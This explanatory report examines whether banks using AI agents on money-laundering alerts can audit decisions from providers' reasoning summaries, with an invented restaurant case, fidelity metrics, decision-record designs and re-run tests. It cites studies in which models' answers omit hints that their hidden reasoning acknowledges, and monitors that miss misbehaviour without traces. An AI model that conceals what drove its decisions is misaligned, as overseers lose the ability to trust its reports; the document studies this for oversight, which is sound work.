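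The weak point in this argument is the assumption that showing traces to users leads providers to penalize them in training. The experiment tested such a penalty, but a provider can show a trace without applying one. Anthropic did this in February 2025, when it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning without having given it the company's standard character training, and warned users that the text might seem detached as a result. Baker and colleagues list showing traces to users as one of several incentives for providers to put training pressure on the traces, because traces that users see have to comply with usage policies. A company could resist that incentive, but Anthropic's experience doesn't settle whether companies would, since it stopped showing full traces after one model generation, citing misuse.

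Even if companies would give in to the incentive, it doesn't follow that the summary is enough for a bank. The case for protecting the trace depends on the trace containing evidence that the model's actions do not. A bank with an empty reasoning field is in roughly the same position as the monitor that saw only actions, although the figures of 60 and 95 per cent come from programming tasks and may not apply to alerts. A provider that monitors its own traces for cheating or manipulation is also looking for something different from what the bank needs to know. An agent that closes the restaurant's alert on a guess about the owner's travels has made a poor judgement, but a monitor for misbehaviour could miss it.

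When readers see a summary instead of the trace, the pressure to make the text presentable applies to the summary. The advantage is that a provider can train its summarizer to sound careful and inoffensive without affecting the trace. But the analyst then reads only the text that the provider has reason to polish.

### What developers objected to

Some early complaints were about money. In May 2025, Willison, in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, called it frustrating that customers would pay for every token of Claude 4's full reasoning but receive a summary. He first took the documentation to mean that developers could no longer estimate costs from the token counts, then realised the warning was only that those counts would not match the visible text. Anthropic specified in 2025 that customers would not pay for the tokens used to write the summary.

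McCanna, a user of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, raised an objection closer to a bank's. He complained that his own machine held no accessible record of the logic his agent had used. He could log the inputs, outputs and actions, but not "the actual reasoning that drove the agent's behavior". He also found the documentation indirect and thought an inattentive reader could miss that the text was a summary. Anthropic's current wording is harder to misread, but it doesn't give him access to the reasoning.

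When OpenAI introduced hidden reasoning, it said it would partly make up for the disadvantages by teaching the model to reproduce any useful ideas from the trace in the answer. For someone solving an equation, that could be nearly as good as the trace. But an auditor often needs an idea that the model considered and rejected, and the model has little reason to put such an idea in its answer. For example, an agent that had decided the season explained the deposits had no reason to mention the distant branch.

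### What providers claim for their summaries

Anthropic makes the most specific claim, that summarization "preserves the key ideas" of Claude's reasoning. The phrase appeared in the Claude 4 documentation in 2025 and was still there in November 2026, but Anthropic does not define a key idea. Anthropic also says that in summaries from Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, which helps developers improve their prompts. A log from one of these models may therefore cover a consideration raised early in the reasoning more fully than one raised late, regardless of which matters more to the case.

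A provider could test its summarizer in two quite different ways. A content test asks whether summaries contain material that users should not see. A fidelity test compares each summary with its trace, and needs at least two measures:

completeness = considerations in the trace that the summary reports ÷ all considerations in the trace

accuracy = claims in the summary that the trace supports ÷ all claims in the summary

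The restaurant's trace contains five considerations: the amounts just under the threshold, the possibility of structuring, the distant branch, the guess about the owner's travels, and last year's takings. The summary reports only the amounts and last year's takings, so its completeness is 40 per cent. Nothing in it conflicts with the trace, so its accuracy is 100 per cent, and it would also pass a content test. A provider could therefore report excellent results for accuracy and content while its summaries regularly left out what an examiner most needed. Even the completeness score gives all five considerations equal weight, although a compliance officer would consider some more important than others.

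OpenAI's account of its summarizer is about content, and Anthropic gives no measurements to support its claim about key ideas. Either company may have results internally or in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. But a bank that relies on the developer documentation has only the assurance, with no error rate, test set or list of what the summarizer tends to omit.

Anthropic recommends its summaries for applications that show reasoning to users, and OpenAI introduced its summaries to partly replace the full trace for people reading a chat. The providers do not offer the summaries as audit evidence in that documentation. The bank or its software vendor treats a summary as audit evidence by filing it under a heading such as "reasoning", and the three arguments for withholding the full trace do not support that use.

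### Proposals for more disclosure

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly report on the condition of their models' traces. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, they chose five indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored for informativeness and practicality and discussed with about ten researchers:

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
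|---|---|
| Access | Full traces and relevant details of the model's architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the trace, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the trace reflects the model's computation |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that a monitor misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor performs with the trace than with actions alone |

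They accept the concerns about distillation and dangerous content, and would therefore give access only to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has already received full traces from several developers under agreed terms for a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may share full traces with outsiders where this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective. A banking supervisor might qualify for access as a government body, but an ordinary bank would not obviously qualify.

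Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that no company reported all five indicators, though each had been reported by at least one. The companies also used different tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Davies and Bearman hope that publication would discourage companies from letting their traces deteriorate, but their main example only partly supports this. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's traces were substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. The disclosure drew considerable criticism, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

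The naturalness score could be useful to a bank that never sees a trace. Davies and Bearman cite an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents in which "plain-language interpretations" appear beside the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. If traces become harder to read, a summarizer has to interpret them as well as shorten them, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. If the score fell, the bank would have reason to trust its summaries less.

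All five indicators describe the full trace, and most of them describe a model's behaviour across many tasks. A bank would also need figures on how complete and accurate the summaries are, preferably from cases that resemble its alerts. A provider could have an outside evaluator produce those figures without releasing traces to customers, so the three arguments for secrecy don't rule out publishing the figures.

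## What banks could keep instead of a summary

A bank that doubts its provider's summaries could try to obtain the full trace, but it may have to change models to do so. It could instead stop relying on reasoning text and record things a reviewer can check, such as the deposits the agent looked up and the rule it applied. This would mainly change what the bank's own software stores.

### The case for the full trace

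General guidance on AI agents supports keeping the full trace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of agents log reasoning traces along with inputs, lookups and outcomes. It recommends that these traces include the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The restaurant agent's dismissal of the distant branch is an example of what such a trace would include.

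*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a set of design patterns for agents, also lists recording the reasoning chain as one task of an audit trail, so that people can learn why an agent acted. The sample code for the pattern stores the time, the session, the action and any error, but not the reasoning.

A bank that uses a commercial model through the standard interface can't follow this advice, because it never receives the text. It could run an open-weight model, negotiate access with its provider, or archive the encrypted reasoning blocks in case someone can read them later.

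An open-weight model gives the bank the most to keep, provided the bank saves the reasoning trace when it arrives. OpenAI tells companies that run gpt-oss to drop earlier reasoning from the model's input once the model has given a final answer and a new turn begins. If the bank's log is just a copy of the latest conversation, an analyst could erase the reasoning behind the disposition by asking a follow-up question.

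A bank that runs the model itself can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, which helps when someone wants to repeat an old decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared repeated runs on 50 synthetic compliance alerts. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model on a local machine, gave the same decision in all eight runs of every alert. GPT-OSS 20B, also run locally, did so on 43 of the 50. Claude Sonnet 4, accessed through Anthropic's API, gave the same decision in all three runs on 41. The number of runs and the settings differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. A model can also be consistently wrong, for example by closing the restaurant's alert eight times for the same bad reason.

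Negotiated access to the reasoning traces, which Anthropic once offered for Claude 4, would let the bank keep using its commercial model. The contract would have to specify which models it covers, who at the bank may read the traces, and whether an examiner may read them too.

The provider could also keep the traces and release one when the bank or its supervisor asks. This would partly address the worry about distillation, because no customer would hold traces in bulk. But it would conflict with agreements under which OpenAI retains none of a customer's data. A bank with such an agreement may hold the only copy of the reasoning, in encrypted form that only OpenAI can decrypt.

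### What an archived encrypted block can prove

Archiving the encrypted blocks is easiest, since the bank already receives them, but neither the bank nor an examiner can read them. In their explanations of how the blocks work, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers to decrypt an old block for a customer or an examiner, or states how long a block stays usable. A bank that wants either assurance needs to have it written into its contract.

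The documented conditions suggest that blocks become less usable over time. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks, so an archive of their blocks would become useless if Anthropic retired both models. Blocks from those two models, and from Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so a merger or a change of supplier could leave a bank unable to use its own archive. OpenAI's checks on reused reasoning create similar problems. A bank can reuse a block only if it has archived the whole request around it, unaltered.

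*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that records of an agent's work need explicit claims and explicit assumptions about whom to trust. The following applies that approach to the restaurant's archived block. In it, a hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

| What the bank has | What it can show | Whom the examiner must trust |
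|---|---|---|
| The encrypted block | The bank stored a string with this alert | The bank |
| The block and a dated hash held by an outsider | Nobody has changed the string since that date | The outsider, for the date |
| A block that Anthropic's servers accept | A Claude model generated the reasoning | Anthropic |
| A block and the provider's decrypted text | What the trace contains | The provider, for the match between text and string |

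The item in the last row would give the examiner real evidence, but only the provider can supply it. Until it does, the archive is mostly useful in case a court or a future contract requires the provider to produce the text. The archive costs little and may be worth keeping, provided nobody at the bank describes it to an examiner as a readable record.

The bank could also send the old case back with its blocks and ask the model why it set the branch aside. If the provider accepted the blocks, the model would have its original working text. Its reply would still be new text, and it might refuse to answer.

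### What the full trace would cost

Storage is a small part of the cost. If an investigation ran to 10,000 tokens at roughly four characters each, its trace would take up about 40 kilobytes. A million of these traces would take up about 40 gigabytes, which is less than many phones can store.

A bank that requires readable reasoning traces gives up many of the most capable models and has to run and secure an open-weight model itself. If that model misses more structuring than a commercial one, the bank's decisions will be worse even though its records are better. The bank would have to test both models on its own past alerts to see which one misses more.

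Traces also contain guesses about customers, which are awkward personal data to keep. The bank already holds the deposit records, but the remark that the restaurant's owner may have been travelling is speculation about a named customer. In a sanctions alert, an agent might speculate at length about the nationality or family ties of someone who only shares a name with a listed person. The bank would then have to protect that speculation and decide who may read it. A trace may also repeat the instructions the agent was given, which would help anyone trying to avoid the bank's controls.

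Someone then has to read the traces, and an automated reviewer may not be good enough. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code from a security task, another model's full trace and answer, and the correct answer. Across three sets of responses, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it accepted a claim about a memory overflow that the human reviewers rejected as technically wrong. Software vulnerabilities are very different from cash deposits, but a bank shouldn't assume that a second model would have flagged the guess about the owner's travels.

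### The case for evidence and actions

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) argues instead that a complete raw transcript is "neither necessary nor always safe". It proposes recording standard categories, reason codes, identifiers and hashes. When an agent explains a proposed action, a server checks the explanation against information the model does not control, such as the current policy and a trusted description of the tool. The paper's prototype only drafts actions, so it does not yet show that the method works when an agent carries them out.

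*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* applies much the same idea to bank alerts. The model must cite a record for each material claim and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. Another program then rejects citations of records that don't exist and amounts that don't match. On synthetic data, 98 per cent of the full system's citations pointed to real records, compared with 62 per cent for a language model without retrieved evidence. The cited evidence contained the facts stated in 88 per cent of the full system's sentences, compared with 54 per cent for the other model.

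The separate list of contradicting evidence would help in the restaurant case. The agent would have to either list the distant branch or leave an omission that a reviewer could spot by comparing the list with the deposit records. The checking program would miss the omission because it tests only what the model cites.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's own account, implies that a bank could keep a record of an agent's lookups instead of a reasoning summary, though it does not argue for this directly. It describes an agent that checked the identity and background of a financial institution's customers. The first logs were good enough for fixing software faults, but an auditor who started from a case number could not reliably find the lookups behind the decision. The developers then required every lookup to include the case number, and internal audit could rebuild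 the whole chain of calls. The paper treats that chain as sufficient for the audit and does not rely on a reasoning trace.

With this approach, the bank's own systems supply most of the evidence, so a provider can't blank it out by changing a default setting.

Supporters of keeping the full trace can still object that the stored lookups would be the same whether the agent overlooked the distant branch or considered it and moved on. A bank that keeps no trace needs another way to investigate which happened.

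### A decision record for the restaurant

The record below shows what a bank could keep under the second view. The entries are invented for a case where the bank uses a recent Claude model with summaries switched on. The record keeps reasoning text as commentary, and a separate field shows who or what wrote each text.

| Field | What the bank stores | The restaurant's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One number, repeated on every lookup, text and sign-off | Alert 20417 |
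| Trigger | The monitoring rule, its version and the transactions that set it off | Cash rule 7, version 3; six deposits |
| Model and software | The model name in the response, the settings sent, the version of the agent's software | Claude Opus 5.5; summary on; agent software 2.8 |
| Instructions | The exact prompt and tool descriptions, with versions | Cash-alert prompt, version 12 |
| Lookups | Name, inputs, full result, time, errors and retries | Deposits; customer file; account history |
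| Rule applied | The clause of the bank's procedure that permits the disposition | Clause 4.2, closure for a documented seasonal pattern |
| Evidence | Records for and against, and anything missing | For: last year's takings. Against: two deposits 200 miles away. Missing: who made them |
| Disposition | The model's final output and the software's reading of it | "Closed, seasonal trade"; read as "close" |
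| Commentary | Any reasoning text, with its type | Provider's summary |
| Author of each text | The person, model or process that wrote it | Closing note: the agent's model. Summary: Anthropic's summarizer, version unknown. Sign-off: the analyst |
| Human sign-off | Who confirmed the decision, when, and what she opened | M. Reyes, 14:10; opened the note and the summary |
| Checks | Who or what checked which point, and against what | Software compared amounts with deposit records; nobody checked branches |
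| Seal | A hash, the time and a list of gaps | 14:12; no gaps |

The lookup field includes each tool's inputs and results as well as its name. *Auditable Agents* (2026) also lists all three among the things a system should record about an action. A log of tool names alone can make different runs look identical, as in a case from *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5 handled a data-quality problem three times, calling the same four tools in the same order and escalating each time. But in one run it worded its search of past cases differently and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 earlier cases.

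The bank should also collect records of the lookups from two places, the agent's log and the databases the agent queried. Khatchadourian deliberately deleted calls from the records of 48 runs and then compared repeated runs. The records still matched perfectly because the same calls were missing from all of them. A check for required tools caught half the damaged records, and comparison with a second log, written as each call finished, caught all of them.

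If a bank stores both the model's output and the decision its software extracted from it, the bank can check whether the model actually made that decision. In the older experiments behind *Replayable Financial Agents*, the software recorded "investigate" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the model's response to a compliance alert. The logs did not distinguish these defaults from the model's own choices. A bank whose software had the same fault could show an examiner hundreds of decisions that neither a model nor a person had made.

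*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a record that also lists the whole chain of delegation, not only the program that acted last, and the specific policy clauses behind the decision. For the restaurant, the chain might run from the head of compliance, who authorised the agent to close cash alerts, down to the program that closed this one. The bank can black out sensitive fields before sealing the record.

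The entry for checks follows *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which objects to the word "verified" on its own. A record should identify who or what did the check, which evidence it used, how separate the checker was from the agent, and when the check stopped. If the same Claude model wrote the closing note and then approved it, the record should show that.

The commentary could include a similar warning. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who draws a conclusion from reasoning text mark each step of the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. For the restaurant's summary, two steps would be marked "assumed", that the summary matches the full trace and that the trace matches the model's computation. An analyst could still read the summary for clues about where to look.

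These fields are useful only if the software links them. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 stored runs of agents that develop trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor was allowed the same number of lookups for each version of the files. When the files were arranged by stage and linked, the auditor found all the requested evidence and could reconstruct all 44 decisions. With the same files in no particular order, it found 43 per cent of the evidence and reconstructed none of the decisions. The reconstruction reused the model's saved proposal, so it confirmed how the software had handled that proposal but did not test whether the model would make it again.

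### Re-running the restaurant's alert

The bank can test whether the distant branch mattered by giving the agent the same alert many times, with and without that fact, and counting how often it closes the alert. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Would this change your answer?* to investigate unexpected behaviour in language models. They changed one part of a prompt, collected 30 responses to each version, and compared how often the behaviour appeared.

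The bank first has to hold everything else constant, including the model, the instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's records as they stood on the day. Khatchadourian warns in the replay protocol that saving the answers to the agent's earlier lookups is not enough, because the agent may make new ones in a later run. The bank therefore needs a frozen copy of the relevant records that covers every lookup the agent is allowed to make.

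If the tester deletes the branch codes from two deposits, the agent may react to the missing data, so it is better to replace the codes with that of the restaurant's usual branch and to change any other record that mentions the distant branch. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits that changed several things at once, because nobody could tell which change had caused the effect.

The test can start at the beginning of the case or partway through. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that search for documents, removed one document from a set of results and replayed the search from that point, keeping the earlier steps as logged. The bank could do the same from the point where the deposit records arrived. With a commercial model, the bank could use the archived blocks for this without reading them. The blocks from before the deposit lookup restore the agent's earlier reasoning, and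 they should pass the provider's checks because the edit comes after them.

Suppose the bank runs each version 50 times. Without the distant-branch fact, the agent closes the alert in 46 runs, or 92 per cent. With it, the agent closes the alert in 31 runs, or 62 per cent. The uncertainty follows from the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

difference = 0.92 − 0.62 = 0.30

standard error = √(0.92 × 0.08 / 50 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 50) ≈ 0.079

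95 per cent interval = 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.079 ≈ 0.15 to 0.45

The fact therefore lowers the closure rate by about 30 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 15 to 45. The interval is far from zero, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

The restaurant's summary omits the branch, but the test shows that this fact counts against closure. The file records a firm "Closed, seasonal trade", yet the same agent, given all the facts, left the alert open in 19 of 50 runs. Even a perfect summary of a perfect trace could not show this variation, because both describe a single run. A compliance officer could act on it without knowing the cause, for instance by having a person review any alert on which repeated runs give different results.

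The full trace could still be accurate. In the original run, the agent closed the alert despite the branch, and it may have set that fact aside, as it said. The test measures how the agent tends to handle this alert, so it can't show what happened in a single run.

Sometimes, though, a re-run contradicts a trace. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reason given in its trace was the show's fame. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. A reviewer relying on the complete trace would have attributed the choice to the show's fame rather than its position in the list.

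### What a re-run can miss

The agent the bank tests may differ from the one that made the decision. A provider can retire a model, and *DFAH-Bench* points out that identical recorded settings do not guarantee identical computation at the provider. The bank can limit this problem by testing soon after the decision and alternating the two versions, so that any change at the provider affects both. It can largely avoid the problem by using an open-weight model.

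The bank also cannot switch the randomness off. Anthropic's recent models reject any change to the settings that control it, and Khatchadourian notes that a fixed seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, does not ensure identical results. Small tests are therefore misleading. An agent that closes the restaurant's alert 62 per cent of the time has about a 24 per cent chance of closing it in all three runs of a test, and the bank might then conclude that the decision was stable. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side, however, would take about 475 runs of each version.

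When a bank tests many facts, random variation can also make some appear to matter when they don't. If it tests 20 facts that have no effect, it should expect about one 95 per cent interval to exclude zero by chance. It helps to include controls, which are changes that should make no difference. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* includes some, such as reordering equivalent transactions. If a change like that moved the restaurant's closure rate by 20 points, the 30-point change for the branch would be much weaker evidence that the branch mattered.

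That paper also removed key evidence that the model had cited and reran the model. Its full system scored 0.76 for responding appropriately, which meant dropping the citation and adjusting its rationale or decision. A version without such checks scored 0.57. The data were synthetic, and the score depends on someone's view of how the decision should change, which may be the point in dispute for real alerts.

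Testing every alert would cost too much. Karvonen and colleagues quote a price of 25 dollars per million output tokens for Claude Opus, so testing one fact with 100 runs of 10,000 tokens each would cost 25 dollars, plus the charge for input. A bank could afford that for a sample of closed cases or for a case that an examiner questions.

A small sample may still help predict how an agent behaves in general. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) found that a test with five documents predicted how open-weight models would decide after reading 45 different ones, though it missed some cases in which the evidence did sway the model. For OpenAI's current Codex agents, the test could instead overstate the evidence's influence, since they still reacted to short tests but were much harder to steer over a long feed.

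The hardest limit is that testers won't think to test every fact. A tester might test the amounts, the branch and last year's takings but not the order of the deposits in the table, which could matter as the order of the shows did. A test can also fail to reveal that a fact matters. If the restaurant's low risk rating and its seasonal takings would each be enough for closure, removing only one won't change the outcome, and the tester may wrongly dismiss both.

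*Bridge Evidence* suggests a partial remedy. At every step, it removed each of the ten documents in turn instead of guessing which one mattered. A bank could test the restaurant's retrieved records the same way, with 100 runs per item. The full trace would shorten the search by showing the bank what to test first, because it explicitly mentions the distant branch, which a bank with only the summary would have to find for itself.

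## How far a summary departs from the full trace

A bank that stores only the provider's summary relies on the summarizer to keep whatever a reviewer might later question. People who accept the summary as a record assume the summarizer usually does this, while those who want the full trace suspect it drops the doubts and rejected ideas that matter most in an audit. Neither side has much direct evidence, because commercial providers return only the summary and researchers would need the full trace to compare the two. Most experiments therefore use open-weight models or study a related question, such as which parts of the trace a model's answer omits.

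### Four ways a summary can fail

A summary can leave something out (omission), present a guess as settled (lost doubt), add something not in the trace (invented content), or rearrange the steps (altered order). Each row below uses an invented variant of the restaurant's trace.

| Failure | Full trace | Summary | What the analyst may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Two deposits at a branch 200 miles away. Odd." | No mention of branches | The agent found nothing odd about the location |
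| Lost doubt | "The owner may have been travelling." | "The owner was travelling." | Someone established where the owner was |
| Invented content | Nothing about card receipts | "Card receipts rose along with the cash." | The agent checked a second source |
| Altered order | "Probably seasonal. Do last year's takings agree? Yes." | "Takings rose at this time last year, so the deposits are seasonal." | The evidence led the agent to the explanation |

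A summary that changes the order of the reasoning can mislead, even if the facts and the conclusion stay the same. In mathematics, this happens when a model starts with an answer and checks that it fits, and the summary presents the check as a derivation. The answer may well be right, but the reader credits the model with a method it did not use. In the restaurant's case, an agent that started from "probably seasonal" may have stopped looking as soon as it found one record that fit.

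The analyst is most likely to catch invented content. If the bank keeps the lookups, she can see that the agent never requested any card receipts. She might also notice that the summary dropped the agent's doubt if she asks which record could have shown where the owner was. She can't use the stored lookups to tell whether the summary left out parts of the reasoning or changed their order.

### Recall and the bad-item rate

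To measure these failures, a researcher can split both texts into separate items and match them. Recall, another name for completeness, is the share of trace items that the summary retains. The bad-item rate is one minus accuracy, or the share of summary items that are absent from the trace or contradict it. Suppose that the restaurant's trace, taken over the whole investigation, contains 12 items:

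| Item in the full trace | Retained in the summary |
|---|---|
| Six cash deposits in ten days | Yes |
| Every amount just under 10,000 dollars | Yes |
| Structuring is possible | No |
| Two deposits at a branch 200 miles away | No |
| The distance is odd | No |
| The owner may have been travelling | No |
| Takings rose at this time last year | Yes |
| Last year's rise was smaller | No |
| The customer has a low risk rating | No |
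| No earlier alerts on the account | No |
| Seasonal trade explains the amounts | Yes |
| Close the alert | Yes |

The summary has six items, the five marked "yes" and the invented claim about card receipts. So

recall = 5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.42

bad-item rate = 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.17

A better summarizer might keep nine of the 12 items and add no invented ones, raising recall to 0.75 and cutting the bad-item rate to zero. But if the three missing items were the distant branch, the remark that it was odd, and the guess about the owner's travels, the analyst would still have no reason to reopen the alert. The two-item summary "Two deposits at a branch 200 miles away. Close the alert" would help her far more, even though its recall is only 0.17.

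Weighting the items can correct for this. If the distant branch counts for ten and every other item for one, the weights add up to 21. The nine-item summary then scores 9 ÷ 21, or 0.43, and the two-item summary scores 11 ÷ 21, or 0.52. But a compliance officer who has never read the trace can't assign a weight to an item she doesn't know about.

The scores also depend on how strictly the grader matches items. If "The owner was travelling" were added to the six-item summary, a lenient grader would accept it as a match for "may have been travelling", raising recall to 0.50 and lowering the bad-item rate to 0.14. A strict grader would count it as a contradiction, leaving recall at 0.42 and raising the bad-item rate to 0.29. Changing the order of the items affects neither score, because a grader can match them in any order.

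### Why doubts and rejected ideas drop out

Some summarizers lose rejected ideas because they are instructed to report results. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) includes the prompt its system uses to shorten a trace one segment at a time. The prompt instructs the summarizer to give each segment's "most important conclusion or core logical outcome", with any relevant equations or values. In the restaurant passage, the agent notices the distant branch, guesses at an explanation and moves on. The only outcome is that the agent set something aside, so a summarizer with this prompt might skip the passage or turn the guess into a finding.

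That prompt serves a research system that prunes a model's own context, and commercial providers may instruct their summarizers quite differently. But any summarizer told to give the key points has to choose which points are key, and it can easily leave out an idea that the model abandoned.

Summaries can also omit failed attempts when the request explicitly asks for them. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 playing the 24 game, in which a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. The model explored many candidate solutions, but when the researchers asked it to summarize all its attempts, it recalled only a small subset. The researchers suggest that the model had not been trained to summarize its reasoning faithfully and that recent text influences its output too much. Other systems may favor earlier text instead, since Anthropic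 says that summaries from some of its older models are most detailed at the start. The 24 game is only an example, and the paper gives no error rate for it. The model was also summarizing its own work, and a separate summarizer might do better.

In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) gave a small open-weight reasoning model 64 unrelated multiplication problems in a single prompt and interrupted it every 2,048 tokens. A separate model then summarized the work so far in at most 128 tokens. The reasoning model continued from the question, this summary and the last 128 tokens of its trace.

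Before Cao and Xie trained the summarizer, only 51.8 per cent of its summaries stated which problems the model had already solved, which is about the most basic fact a progress summary can contain. After training, 90.0 per cent did so with the same instruction. Training also raised the share of correct answers from 72.9 to 82.2 per cent. Copying the last 256 tokens of the trace gave 74.0 per cent, slightly better than the untrained summaries.

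In one run, the untrained summarizer wrote a fluent summary that looked like a complete multiplication question and omitted the more than 50 problems that remained. The reasoning model solved that question and behaved as if the whole task were finished. Commercial summarizers are presumably much stronger than the 4-billion-parameter model in this experiment and can write more than 128 tokens, so the percentages don't apply to them. Even so, two summarizers with identical instructions can differ greatly in what they retain.

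Cao and Xie's training method also offers another way to define fidelity. If C is the full context, S is the shorter text that replaces it, and π(· | C) is the model's probability distribution over what it writes next, a good summary satisfies

π(· | S) ≈ π(· | C)

By this definition, the model should continue from the summary much as it would from the full text. The researcher doesn't have to count items. But in practice the definition strongly favoured summaries that copied the end of the trace, and Cao and Xie had to adjust the scoring to discourage that.

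The restaurant alert shows a deeper problem with using this definition for audits. Once the agent has set the distant branch aside and written that seasonal trade explains the amounts, it will probably write "close the alert" next, whether or not the earlier passage is still there. A summary could therefore score almost perfectly while omitting the branch, which a reviewer would need to know about to challenge the decision.

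Researchers have studied invented content for longer in summaries of ordinary documents. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human-written summaries were more faithful to the source than those of five language models in about 68 per cent of paired comparisons. When the models first had to list the most important claims and the evidence for each, the figure fell to 65 per cent. A reasoning trace is messier than most documents because it contains abandoned ideas and statements that the model later corrects, so there is little reason to expect fewer errors in its summary.

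### Comparisons with the full trace

*How Much Does a Reasoning Summary Reveal?* (Algaba and colleagues, 2026), as described by Mobini and colleagues, is the most direct test of summaries as evidence and gives them some support. The study used three benchmarks and five open-weight models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families to compare how well one could judge whether an answer was correct from the response, a model-written summary of the trace, the full trace or signals inside the model. Without the original prompt, summaries provided most of the information that full traces did for ranking answers by correctness, but they added little when the prompt was available.

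The result with the prompt included is the relevant one for a bank, because a reviewer has the alert and usually the records too. It suggests that a summary would do little to help her judge whether the agent was right. The study also tested a narrower question than a reviewer would ask. A summary can help predict whether "close" is the correct answer even if it omits a fact from the full trace that would make her reopen the case.

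*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) found that the hidden reasoning of commercial models was more detailed than the summaries providers display, though the comparison was qualitative.

Other studies compare the full trace with the model's answer to the user. They plant a misleading hint in a question and check whether the model acknowledges it in the trace, the answer or both. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which tested open-weight models, a monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4 per cent of the cases in which the model acknowledged the hint's influence in its trace. For Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, it would have missed more than 90 per cent, although some of Step-3.5-Flash's answers were cut short.

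*Lie to Me* (2026), which included both of these models, found similar gaps by searching for words such as "professor" or "grader" that would reveal the hint:

| Model | Traces that mention the hint | Answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 89.6% | 1.3% |

These rates are approximate because a keyword search can count a passing mention or miss a paraphrase. But no plausible error in the word lists would close gaps of more than 80 points.

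In a bank, a hint might be an old remark in the restaurant's customer file, such as "owner well known to branch, no concerns". The agent could acknowledge in its trace that this remark settled the matter, yet mention only seasonal trade in its closing note. The hint studies bear most directly on the closing note, since the model writes it as part of its answer. They are weaker evidence about summaries, because a summarizer's job is to report the reasoning rather than answer the question, so it may well retain more hints. Researchers could settle this by summarizing the same traces and running the same search on the summaries.

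### What changed in GPT-5.5's summaries

Mobini and colleagues had GPT-5.5 suggest references for 1,000 scientific papers, which produced a large sample of a commercial provider's reasoning summaries. When they raised the reasoning effort from low to high, the median summary grew from 74 to 248 words, and the share of references they could match to a real publication rose from 78.3 to 84.8 per cent.

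The summaries also sounded more careful at high effort. GPT-5.5 scored each one from 1 to 5 on four features: caution about the model's knowledge, checks that a reference was not newer than the paper citing it, checks that it existed, and checks of details such as authors and titles. All four scores were higher at high effort. At low effort, 82.5 per cent of cases scored only 1 or 2 for caution and 95.9 per cent did so for checking details, with missing summaries counted as 1. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same summaries lower scores, but these also rose at high effort.

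Longer summaries have more room for cautious remarks. At high effort, caution appeared in 53 per cent of summaries between 51 and 100 tokens and in 99 per cent of those above 600. Length does not fully explain the difference between effort levels, because caution appeared in only 19 per cent of low-effort summaries between 51 and 100 tokens. Low-effort summaries more often discussed the list's formatting and organisation, while high-effort summaries more often discussed influential sources, their dates and their relevance.

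An auditor could not have picked out the better reference lists in this study by how careful the summaries sounded. Within each effort setting, cases whose summaries expressed more caution or checking did not consistently have more verifiable references. Difficult papers may have led to both more caution and more errors, so the study doesn't show that checking was useless.

Full traces may carry a clearer signal of error. Mobini and colleagues cite work by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2026), who found that uncertain wording in full traces tended to accompany incorrect answers. If that also holds for bank alerts, a summary that drops the doubt in "odd, but the owner may have been travelling" removes a warning that the answer may be wrong. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it is too early to conclude that summarizing erased the signal in GPT-5.5's case.

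Mobini and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-5.5 checked more at high effort or its summarizer just reported more. They acknowledge that the length and content of the summaries may partly reflect the summarizer's conventions. A bank that switches its agent from low to high effort should expect its files to sound more thorough, but it would need to check the decisions themselves to know whether they had improved.

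### What readers notice

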